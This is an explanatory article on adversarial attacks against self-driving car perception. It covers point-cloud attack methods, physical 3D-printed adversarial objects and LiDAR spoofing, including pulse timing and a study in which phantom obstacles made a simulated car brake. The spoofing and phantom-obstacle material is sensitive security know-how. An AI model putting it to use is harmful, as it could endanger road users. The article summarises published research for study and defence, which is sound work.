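# Adversarial attacks on 3D point clouds and camera-LiDAR perception in self-driving cars

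## How does a self-driving car see in 3D, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

A self-driving car has to know where other road users are before it can choose a speed or path. It locates them using sensors and neural networks, which are programs that learn their task from examples. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the system as a stack of layers. The sensing layer contains cameras, LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance), radar and other instruments. In the perception layer, neural networks identify objects such as cars and pedestrians from the raw readings, and a decision layer then sets speed and steering.

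An adversarial attack on perception deliberately changes the scene, a sensor's signal or the recorded data so that the perception layer produces a wrong output. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real object, while a phantom attack makes it report an object that does not exist.

Attacks usually target a 3D object detector, a model that takes sensor data and returns boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Seven numbers describe each box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. The software discards boxes that score below a cut-off, so to hide a car, an attacker only needs to push the scores of the boxes around it below that cut-off.

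### How LiDAR turns time into distance

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and times the echo. The pulse travels to the target and back, so the distance is half the round trip:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and $t$ is the time between pulse and echo. If the echo arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 30 metres there and back, so the target is 15 metres away. An error of one nanosecond in $t$ changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

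Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, calls this direct timing the most popular method at present. In the design Guo describes, a light detector produces a voltage, a circuit compares it with a fixed threshold, and a fast clock records when the voltage crosses that threshold. Guo's model sets the threshold at five times the background noise, which keeps the chance of a false trigger below 3 in 10 million per comparison. This protects well against noise but doesn't identify the source of a strong pulse, and Guo notes that sunlight and other devices can disturb these sensors. A different design sends out a continuous beam of changing frequency and mixes the echo with a reference copy. Guo writes that stray light does not affect this design; Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, more cautiously say that it can reduce interference.

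LiDAR records a point only if the echo is strong enough to cross the detection threshold. The received power falls with the square of the distance, as Li and Ibanez-Guzman show, so an object ten times as far away returns a hundredth of the light. The power also depends on the surface's material and the angle at which the beam strikes it. A dark or slanted surface can therefore return too weak an echo and leave no point in the scan.

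The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to cover a whole scene. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) sorts the hardware into mechanical units with rotating parts, solid-state units that steer the beam electronically or light the whole scene with one flash, and hybrids. In the scanning types, each measurement combines a distance with the direction of the beam at that instant, and trigonometry converts the pair into coordinates $(x, y, z)$. Because the direction comes from the sensor's own aim and only the distance comes from the echo, a false echo can only place a point nearer or farther along the beam.

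### What a point cloud has and what it lacks

A LiDAR scan produces a point cloud, which is a set of 3D points, usually with the brightness of each echo. The point cloud gives distances directly, whereas a network working from a camera image has to infer them. But the image records edges, colour and lighting, which the network can use to tell a van from a bus. The point cloud has no colour and far less detail.

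LiDAR records far fewer points than a camera records pixels. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports that frames in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving data, average 177,000 points from five LiDARs together. A single image from the front camera has nearly 2.5 million pixels. The points also thin out quickly with distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which describes another driving dataset, reports that a labelled object contains up to about 12,000 points at 3 metres but at most 100 at 80 metres. At long range, a network may therefore have to recognise a car from a few dozen points, so changing ten of them alters a large share of its data on that car.

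The arrangement of the data also affects how the networks are designed. Pixels sit in a regular grid, so each one has neighbours in known places, while the points in a point cloud are irregularly spaced and have no fixed order. Saving the points in a different order doesn't change the scan.

### Two ways for a network to read points

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, took on the ordering problem directly. A set of $n$ points has $n!$ possible orderings, and the network should give the same output for all of them. Their solution was to process each point separately and then combine the results with an operation that ignores order:

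$$f(S) = \gamma\left(\max_{x_i \in S} h(x_i)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the point cloud. The same small network, $h$, turns each point into a list of $K$ numbers, called features. Taking the maximum of each feature over all points reduces a cloud of any size to one list of $K$ numbers. A last network, $\gamma$, turns this list into class scores. Near the start, a small side network also aligns the cloud by estimating a geometric transformation and applying it to the whole cloud, so that shapes reach the main network in a similar pose.

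Because the maximum keeps only the highest value of each feature, at most $K$ points determine the output. Qi and colleagues named these the critical point set. Removing any other point leaves the output unchanged, as does adding points whose values don't exceed any existing maximum.

Qi and colleagues used this to explain why PointNet withstands missing and stray points. The argument is reasonable for accidental damage, since random loss often spares the critical points or removes only a few. But the theorem applies only if those points survive, and an attacker can identify the critical points and change them.

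PointNet's main test was to classify single objects, such as a chair or an aeroplane, from a library of computer models. A street scan contains many objects but is mostly empty space. Detectors for driving usually begin by dividing that space into cells, which are either small boxes or squares of ground seen from above. The detector summarises the points in each cell, then works with the summaries.

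*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes a fast detector that often appears in research on attacks. It divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide, each the base of a vertical column. To detect cars, it uses a grid covering about 70 by 80 metres, which makes 220,000 squares. A typical scan puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of them, so around 97% are empty.

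Within each occupied column, a simplified PointNet turns every point into 64 features and keeps the maximum of each feature across the column's points. The detector then places these 64 numbers at the column's position on the ground. The result is laid out like an image, with 64 values per pixel instead of a photograph's three, so an ordinary image network can search it for cars. This design lets the detector process 62 scans per second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet, an earlier design that uses 3D cells.

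Other systems use simpler summaries. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) mentions the average height and average brightness of the points in a cell. Cells make attacks harder because the number of points in a cell stays the same as a point moves, then jumps when the point crosses the cell's boundary. Standard attack methods follow smooth slopes, so they need some approximation to handle these jumps.

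### Combining camera and LiDAR

Cameras are good at identifying objects and LiDAR is good at locating them, so most developers of highly automated cars use both. Combining the two into one set of detections is called fusion, and there are two main ways to do it.

In rule-based fusion, separate models process each sensor's data and fixed rules merge their detections. A typical rule projects the LiDAR model's 3D box onto the image and, if it overlaps enough with a camera box, treats the two as the same object. Cao and colleagues write that engineers like this approach because they can swap one model without rebuilding the other, trace an error to its source, and write safety rules directly into the code. In learned fusion, a neural network combines features from both sensors before it outputs detections. This can be more accurate because the network can use partial evidence that a separate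 model would have discarded. Training determines how much each sensor counts, and engineers cannot read that weighting as an explicit rule.

(Papers also speak of early and late fusion, according to how far each sensor's data have gone through processing before they meet. Rule-based fusion is usually late. Learned fusion can be either.)

Many researchers have hoped that fusion would also protect against attacks. Caesar and colleagues cite the view that several sensors provide redundancy against sabotage as well as failure. Cao and colleagues reason that if an attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at once, some fusion method could always rely on the undeceived one and get the right result.

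I̶t is worth noticing how little that promises.

The argument shows that a suitable method exists, but the car may use a different one. If the camera model reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR model does not, the system could accept a detection from either sensor or require both to agree. Accepting either makes objects harder to hide, because the attacker has to fool both sensors, but fooling one is enough to create a phantom. If both must agree, phantoms are harder to create, but an attacker can hide a real object by fooling only one sensor. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, found that papers often recommend fusion against a new single-sensor attack without testing whether it would help. Two studies from 2021 did test fusion. Cao and colleagues looked for one object that both sensors would miss, and Park and colleagues attacked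 a two-sensor model through the image alone.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Such attacks exploit a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described inputs that look the same as ordinary ones but produce errors, and suggested that they are extremely rare but lie close to virtually every normal input. Their rarity would explain why ordinary testing does not find them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs with small changes deliberately chosen to be the worst case for the model.

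"Worst-case" has an exact meaning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The input is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's internal parameters. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker searches a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest.

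Disagreements about whether an attack is realistic are mostly about $\mathcal{S}$. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ often limits the change in each pixel to a small amount $\varepsilon$. For point clouds, it might limit how far each point may move, or how many points the attacker may add or delete. For a physical object, it might allow only shapes that someone could manufacture. The loss also depends on the attacker's goal. To hide a car from a detector, the attacker can use a loss that grows as the detector's confidence in the car's boxes falls.

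Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search for $\delta$. The gradient of the loss gives, for every number in the input, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The method takes a small step in that direction, and if the step has left the allowed set, moves the input back to the nearest allowed one. Then it repeats:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

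The step size is $\alpha$, the function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and $\Pi$ is the move back into the allowed set. (The word "descent" is a leftover from training, where the same procedure lowers the loss.)

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times around each of several handwritten digits and tiny photographs and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that, for such images, no other method using only gradients would do much better. A harmful change may still exist even if a search finds none. Ruling that out takes a proof, which is the aim of certified robustness and of the method that Mu and colleagues published for point-cloud models in 2022.

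A change that works on one stored image often stops working when the camera moves. For a road attack this would be fatal, since the car approaches and its view changes in every frame. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformation. They optimised the average result over many views at once:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

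Each $t$ is one possible view of the object, with its own angle, distance and lighting, and $T$ is the range of these views. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong label $y^{*}$. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step the computer draws a new sample of views and adjusts the object to work better across all of them.

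Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern made in this way and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. An image classifier of the time labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. The attack worked less well on a baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso", as intended, in 59 photos and a baseball in 10. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. The same approach can be used on LiDAR if the attacker can simulate a scan of the object from each position.

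### The attacker's choices

An attack study must specify what the attacker knows, as well as whether the attack hides a real object or creates a phantom one. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most observe its outputs. One black-box method is transfer, in which attackers develop an attack against their own model and hope that it also works on the target. Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than white-box attacks. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks, and it labelled 46% of small photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. An attacker could plausibly get white-box access to a car's model, because some driving software is open source and, as Cao and colleagues point out, an attacker can buy or rent a car and study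 it.

The attacker must also choose where to intervene. A digital attack edits the stored image or point cloud. It is easy to run and repeat, and it measures the model's weakness, but it requires access to data that someone at the roadside does not have. An attack on the sensor signal works from outside the system. Deng and colleagues divide these attacks into jamming, which swamps the sensor with noise, and spoofing, which feeds it a counterfeit signal. A third option is a physical object whose shape or surface causes the error while every sensor works normally. The choice limits which sensors the attack can affect. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects LiDAR, whereas a change of shape appears in both the image and the point cloud.

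The two surveys seem to disagree about what an attacker needs to know. Deng and colleagues classify sensor attacks as black-box because the attacker needs to understand the hardware but not the network behind it. Khan and colleagues found that LiDAR attacks mostly rely on white-box assumptions. Both can be right, because adding false points to a scan takes knowledge of the sensor, and working out which false points a detector will accept as a car is much easier with access to the detector.

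### The recordings behind the numbers

Few researchers own a self-driving car, so most test attacks on public recordings, mainly from three datasets. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun introduced KITTI in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* in 2012, using a spinning 64-beam LiDAR that scanned ten times a second. nuScenes and Waymo Open followed in 2019.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
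| Recorded in | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View |
| LiDARs | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cameras | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average points per frame | 120,000 | 34,000 | 177,000 |
| Labelled LiDAR frames | 15,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 |
| Labelled 3D boxes | over 200,000 | 1.4 million | 12 million |

KITTI is the oldest and smallest of the three, and the studies that Khan and colleagues list use it most often. It has no night or rain scenes, and its labels cover only objects visible to the front cameras. In nuScenes, 19% of the labelled frames show rain and 12% show night. An attack success rate measured on KITTI therefore covers only clear days and one type of sensor.

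KITTI and nuScenes also score detections differently. KITTI counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box enough. nuScenes uses the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground because, as Caesar and colleagues explain, a small error in position can leave a pedestrian's box with no overlap. If an attack study counts every unmatched box as a miss, an attack that shifts a pedestrian's box by half a metre may be recorded as successfully hiding the pedestrian, even though the car would still detect an obstacle to brake for.

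## How can moving, adding or deleting a few points change what a model sees?

The most direct way to attack a point cloud is to edit its stored coordinates. Researchers have tried this mostly on classifiers rather than detectors. A classifier takes the points of a single object, already separated from its surroundings, and returns one label, such as "chair" or "car".

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) published the first extensive study of such attacks, *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*. They chose to attack PointNet partly because it had held up well against random noise. Their test objects came from ModelNet40, a library of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories, which papers from 2026 still use. They sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object and scaled them to fit inside a ball of radius 1.

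### Shifting points

Each attack had to produce one particular wrong label. To make PointNet label a bottle "sofa", for example, Xiang and colleagues searched for a changed cloud $x'$ that minimises

$$f(x') + \lambda\, D(x, x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\right)$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$. $f$ is the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score for $t$, and it is zero once $t$ scores at least as high. $D$ measures how much the cloud has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Mądry and colleagues' formula puts a fixed limit on the change, whereas the aim here is to find the smallest change that works, with no set limit. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried ten values of $\lambda$ for every attack and kept the best result.

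When the attack only shifts points, each new point has a known original, and $D$ can be the ordinary straight-line distance taken over all coordinates at once:

$$D(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^2}$$

Xiang and colleagues took 25 objects from each of ten classes and moved their points to make the model mistake each object for each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The average L2 distance between the original and altered objects was 0.30, equivalent to moving each of 1,024 points by about 0.01, or 1% of the object's radius.

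### Hausdorff and Chamfer distance

An added point has no original to compare it with, so this measure no longer works. Xiang and colleagues instead found, for each point $y$ in the changed cloud $S'$, the nearest point $x$ in the original cloud $S$. Hausdorff distance keeps the largest of these gaps, and Chamfer distance averages them. In their version, both use squared gaps:

$$D_H = \max_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \lVert x - y \rVert^2, \qquad D_C = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

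For example, a cloud might have four points at the corners of a flat square: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,0). An attacker lifts the last point by 0.2, to (0,1,0.2). The squared distances between the original and moved points are 0, 0, 0 and 0.04. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these, 0.04, and the Chamfer distance is their average, 0.04 / 4 = 0.01.

Suppose the attacker lifts all four points by 0.1 instead. Every squared gap is 0.01, so both distances are 0.01. The Chamfer distance is the same for both attacks, although the first creates a spike and the second leaves a perfect square. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the same spike would add only 0.00004 to the Chamfer distance.

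Papers also define Chamfer distance differently. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) measures the gaps in both directions, from new points to old and from old to new, and doesn't square them. Its formula gives the spike a Chamfer distance of (0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.1, ten times the earlier value. The old-to-new direction matters most for deletion. If the attacker deletes a corner, each remaining point still coincides with an original, so both of Xiang and colleagues' distances are zero. They had ruled out deletion so that the points would still cover the object's surface.

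### Adding points

To add points, Xiang and colleagues copied critical points, the ones that determine PointNet's output, and let the optimisation move the copies. They discarded any copy that barely moved. The attack again succeeded every time. It added 88 points on average when it penalised Hausdorff distance and 51 when it penalised Chamfer distance. The Chamfer version produced more obvious outliers.

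In a harder task, the new points had to form one, two or three compact clusters. Attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time with one cluster, 98.2% with two and 99.3% with three. The single cluster was large, about a quarter as wide as the ball that held the object. In another version, each cluster had to look like a small aeroplane, to imitate drones hovering near the object. These attacks succeeded 54.6% of the time with one aeroplane and 97.3% with three.

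### Why a few points decide the output

Critical points are a good place to start because PointNet keeps only the maximum of each feature. Here is a cloud of four points with two features each, leaving out the network's alignment step:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | **0.8** |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the last part of the network labels the object "car" if the two maxima add up to at least 1.5. Here they add up to 1.7. Deleting both C and D doesn't change the label, because A and B supply the maxima. Deleting only A lowers the first maximum to 0.5, the value from C, so the sum falls to 1.3 and the label changes.

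An attacker can get the same effect by shifting A until its first feature drops to 0.5. Shifting a point can also raise a maximum, even if that point was not critical before. D could move so that its first feature exceeds 0.9, and in a real network with many classes, the higher value may lead to a different label. Shifting can therefore lower or raise the maxima, whereas deletion can only lower them and addition can only raise them.

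Random damage rarely has much effect. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points of each object, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. If a critical point is missing, PointNet uses the point with the next-highest value instead. On a smooth surface, that point is probably a neighbour with a similar value, but an attacker can delete it too.

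### Deleting the right points

*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reported that attacks on the critical points succeed. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019), Wicker and Kwiatkowska measured how much the choice of points matters. They found that about 450 to 500 of the 2,048 points in ModelNet objects were critical. Their algorithm deletes critical points that support the correct label, recalculates the critical set, and repeats until the label changes. It then restores any points it didn't need to delete. In one case, deleting 32 of 2,048 points made PointNet label a man in a winter coat as a plant.

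They also tested real LiDAR data, which few of these studies do. They cut 5,000 objects out of KITTI and trained PointNet to label each as a car, a truck or something else, which it did with 73% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when they deleted a random quarter of the points, and to 49.5% when the algorithm chose which quarter to delete. With three quarters of the points gone, accuracy was 68.5% for random deletion and 0% for the algorithm's choice.

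VoxNet, an older network that divides space into cells, did worse. Its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 0% when the algorithm deleted a quarter of the data, so the weakness isn't specific to how PointNet reads points. An attacker can also find PointNet's critical points without access to the model's internals, by deleting one point at a time and checking whether the output changes. This black-box version took 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

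The critical set identifies which points matter but not how much each one matters. A saliency map fills this gap by giving every point a score. Deletion is all-or-nothing, so it has no gradient to follow. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, therefore replaced it with a gradual movement towards the centre of the cloud, where a point carries almost no information about shape. As a check, they either deleted 100 points from a cloud or moved the same points to its centre, and PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time. The score of point $i$ is

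$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{1+\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre, and $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to 1. A high score means that pulling the point inwards would raise the loss. Zheng and colleagues deleted the five highest-scoring points, recalculated the scores and repeated.

After the attack deleted 200 of each object's 1,024 points, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 44.3%. Accuracy was 87.7% when the same number of points were deleted at random, and 58.1% under the best method based on critical points alone. DGCNN, a network that also compares each point with its neighbours, was 64.2% accurate under the attack.

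The deleted points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects, so not all of the lost accuracy comes from errors peculiar to networks.

### Hiding the change

The first point-shifting methods came almost unchanged from work on images. According to *PWAVEP* (2026), they often left points floating off the surface, where a person can see them and a filter can remove them. Later methods took the surface into account. Normal Attack keeps the change smooth by using the directions that run along the surface. SI-ADV changes coordinates in a way that preserves the shape, and HiT-ADV hides its deformations where the surface is already complex and sharply curved.

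Topo-ADV, by Nampoothiry and colleagues, combines several such penalties in one loss. Besides Chamfer distance, it penalises changes in the direction the surface faces, changes in how sharply it bends, and any point that moves differently from its neighbours. It deliberately changes the object's loops and cavities, on the theory that classifiers rely on them. Its reported success rates reach 100% against PointNet and DGCNN.

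### Making attacks transfer

The 2018 attacks rarely worked on models other than the one they were designed to fool. Xiang and colleagues shifted points in clouds to fool PointNet. Those clouds fooled DGCNN only 1.9% of the time, even when any wrong label counted as a success, and fooled a second PointNet, trained from different starting values, only 5.5% of the time. An attacker who had to guess which model a car uses would have had little chance of fooling it.

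Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, greatly raised these rates with a method called CoSA. A network first compresses each cloud to 384 numbers. In this form, CoSA describes an object as a mixture of five typical examples of its class. It then alters those examples along a few shared directions, and the same network rebuilds the cloud. The idea is that different models rely on the same broad features of a class, so changing those features should mislead all of them.

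In attacks built on PointNet and tested on DGCNN, CoSA succeeded 55.1% of the time and the 2018 method 1.4%. Against PointMamba, a newer design, the rates were 62.7% and 1.3%. Without the typical examples, CoSA's success rate against DGCNN fell to 32.2%.

Tang, Liu and colleagues found that methods that transfer better often distort the shape more. They allowed changes of up to 0.18, almost a fifth of the radius for an object scaled to radius 1. The 2018 method distorted shapes the least of all those they measured.

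### SCP: moving a few points together

Most of these methods move nearly every point. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) instead looks for the fewest points that need to move, and in one example fools PointNet by moving 15 of 1,024. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, December 2025) argues that such methods judge each point separately and so overlook points that are effective only in combination. Its method, SCP ("sparse and cooperative perturbation"), chooses a group of points for their combined effect.

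SCP first ranks the points by the size of their gradient and takes the top 256 as candidates. It then builds up a group one point at a time, using the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how moving one point changes the effect of moving another. A candidate joins if

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(C - B^{\top} A^{-1} B\right) > -10^{-6}$$

Here $A$ is the part of the Hessian for the points already in the group, $C$ is the part for the candidate, $B$ contains the interactions between them, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Apart from the tiny tolerance, this condition keeps the loss curving upwards in every direction the group can move. Finally, SCP optimises the positions of the chosen points as Xiang and colleagues did.

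A bowl-shaped loss helps the attacker because SCP minimises its loss, and in a bowl, a blend of several single-point moves has a lower loss than those moves have on average. (The paper has this inequality the wrong way round.) This property is weaker than the one Tang, Hao and colleagues describe, in which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

They tested SCP on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a set of real indoor scans, against PointNet, DGCNN, a transformer and Mamba3D, which processes the points as a sequence. SCP succeeded in 100% of attacks on every combination and moved between 32 and 62 of the 1,024 points. The results on ModelNet40, with the 2020 method for comparison, were:

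| Classifier | Points moved by SCP | SCP success | Points moved by 2020 method | 2020 method success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34 | 100% | 36 | 89% |
| DGCNN | 62 | 100% | 138 | 74% |
| Transformer (PTv1) | 52 | 100% | 207 | 55% |
| Mamba3D | 49 | 100% | 74 | 73% |

Moving only two points was enough in 88% of attacks on PointNet, but those points had to move much farther than when the attack used 34 points, with a Hausdorff distance about 19 times as large.

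The comparison somewhat favors SCP. Tang, Hao and colleagues tuned SCP for the highest possible success rate but ran the other methods that change few points with the settings from those methods' original papers. They also write that SCP changes 1/100 as many points as methods that move the whole cloud, but their own figures give roughly 1/17 to 1/32. They don't compare SCP with moving the same number of points chosen by gradient alone, so it is hard to tell how much the Hessian test contributes. All the attacks were white-box, and any wrong label counted as success.

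### From stored points to real objects

An attacker at the roadside cannot edit a point cloud in the car's memory, and someone with that access could more simply delete the detector's boxes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that adding their points in the real world was an open question. LiDAR makes this harder because each scan hits slightly different spots on a surface, so the 34 points that SCP selects in one scan have no exact counterparts in the next. These attacks also move points in any direction, whereas a false echo can only move a point along the beam.

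A physical object can cause the error whichever spots the laser hits, if its whole surface is designed to do so. Early attempts computed an adversarial point cloud and then fitted a printable surface to it, but the fitting introduced errors that weakened the attack. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested two such methods on PointNet in simulation and found that they succeeded only 15% and 20% of the time.

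Miao and colleagues started from the surface instead. They represented it as a mesh of triangles, moved the triangles' corners, and sampled new points from the result. To keep the object looking natural, they wanted the deformation to be nearly isometric, which means that it bends the surface without stretching it, as when someone rolls up a sheet of paper. They therefore penalised changes in the Gaussian curvature at each corner $v$:

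$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i(v)}{A(v)}$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles of the triangles that meet at $v$, and $A$ is the area around it. On a flat sheet the angles add up to $2\pi$, so the curvature is zero. At the corner of a cube, three right angles meet and leave a gap of $\pi/2$, so the curvature is positive. This penalty alone cannot rule out stretching, since a flat sheet stretched to twice its size still has zero curvature. Two other penalties, including one on the triangles' edge lengths, help keep the surface smooth and stop it from passing through itself.

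The attack also had to work when the viewpoint changed. Athalye and colleagues' method, expectation over transformation, averages over random views. Miao and colleagues instead searched for the rotations and other changes that weakened the attack most, and optimised the attack to work under those. In simulation with rotations, this raised the success rate against PointNet from 76.2% to 82.5%.

They then 3D-printed 50 objects made with each method, scanned them and gave the scans to PointNet. The attacks succeeded 80.12% of the time with objects optimised against the worst cases and 72.36% with those made with expectation over transformation. Neither percentage is possible with one trial per object, so they must have counted several, but they don't state how many. Tang, Hao and colleagues later restricted SCP to neighbouring points, printed the altered region as a patch and attached it to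 an object. PointNet mislabelled the patched objects they show, but they report no success rate.

Miao and colleagues used a scanner made for digitising objects, not a road LiDAR. A car's LiDAR records only the side of an object that faces the sensor, and at long range it captures far fewer than the 1,024 points used in these tests. A detector must also find the object in the scan before labelling it.

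## How can an outside signal add objects to a LiDAR scan or erase them?

An attacker can also change a point cloud from outside the car by shining light at the sensor. A LiDAR registers any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo, so a false pulse that arrives at the right moment adds a point where the road is empty. Researchers call this LiDAR spoofing.

A false pulse can also erase a true echo. If both reach the sensor during the same measurement and the false pulse is stronger, the sensor records the false one. A point that should have been on a pedestrian then appears elsewhere along the beam, or not at all. For the same reason, adding a false point in front of a wall usually removes a true point from the wall.

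### Why timing is the hard part

In the simplest attack, the attacker receives the LiDAR's pulse and sends it back, as Petit and colleagues did in 2015. This can only create points at least as far away as the attacker. If the attacker is 20 metres from the car, the LiDAR's pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to arrive and the reply takes another 67, so the earliest possible reply looks like an echo from 20 metres. Any delay moves the point farther out. To create a point 5 metres from the car, the attacker needs a false pulse to reach the LiDAR 33 nanoseconds after it fires, and so has to send that pulse 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires.

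The attacker therefore has to predict the next pulse. Early spinning LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out when the later ones will leave and in which direction. Shin and colleagues did this in 2017. The technique, known as synchronised spoofing, lets the attacker choose where each false point appears, but they could create only about ten points, all in one horizontal line.

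### A pattern that Apollo accepts as a car

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such points could make driving software report an obstacle. They attacked a real Velodyne VLP-16 indoors, a spinning LiDAR with 16 lasers that most early spoofing studies used. They could create about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, across 8 degrees of the sensor's view. They then digitally added the points to street scans that the Chinese company Baidu had recorded in California, and ran the detector from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the edited scans.

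At first Apollo reported no obstacle, whether Cao and colleagues replayed their recorded points, placed them in 100 different directions around the car, or tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. A real car just ahead fills a much wider angle and returns many more points.

So they optimised the pattern, using full access to the model. For each of the 512 by 512 cells in Apollo's grid, the network outputs a probability $P$ that the cell belongs to an obstacle and a confidence score $C$. The attack starts from points recorded on the real sensor and changes them only in ways that the laser could plausibly reproduce. It rotates the pattern around the sensor by an angle $\theta$, moves it nearer or farther by $\tau$, and stretches its height by a factor $s$, looking for

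$$\min_{\theta,\,\tau,\,s}\ \sum_{\text{cells}} \left(1 - P \cdot C\right) M$$

The weight $M$ is largest at the spot where the attacker wants the obstacle and decreases with distance from it. Minimising the sum raises both scores near that spot, which Apollo's later steps need to form an obstacle.

A plain gradient search often got stuck because the loss is nearly flat overall but has many small bumps. Small steps end in the nearest dip, and large steps follow misleading slopes. Cao and colleagues spread starting points across the possible angles and distances and searched from each one. This raised the average success rate across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. The rate was about 75% with 60 points. They tested 300 scans from one 30-second recording, so the rate could be quite different on other streets.

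Apollo's cells lose much of the height information, which helps explain how so few false points could create an obstacle. With one pattern of 20 false points, the software also grouped in reflections from the road surface, producing an "obstacle" of 283 points. In Apollo's simulator, which replays recorded data without modelling the physics of driving, a phantom obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to zero within a second.

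### Why 60 points can pass for 2,000

A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why a detector would accept 60 points as a car. They noticed that real cars can return very few points when they are far away or another vehicle blocks the view, and detectors have to recognise these cars too. Detectors may therefore have learned to accept a sparse cluster without checking whether distance or an obstruction explained the missing points.

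To test this, Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved them to just in front of the sensor, with nothing blocking them. A real car in plain view should return all its points, but all three detectors still reported every car, and their confidence almost always changed by less than 10%. Moving 100 cars from more than 30 metres away gave the same result.

They suggest two causes. A detector's network mostly responds to patterns within a small area, so it may not relate a half-hidden car to the van hiding it. Designers also want detectors to recognize a car wherever it is, which makes them insensitive to distance. Both choices are reasonable for ordinary driving, but an attacker can exploit them without knowing anything about the model's internals.

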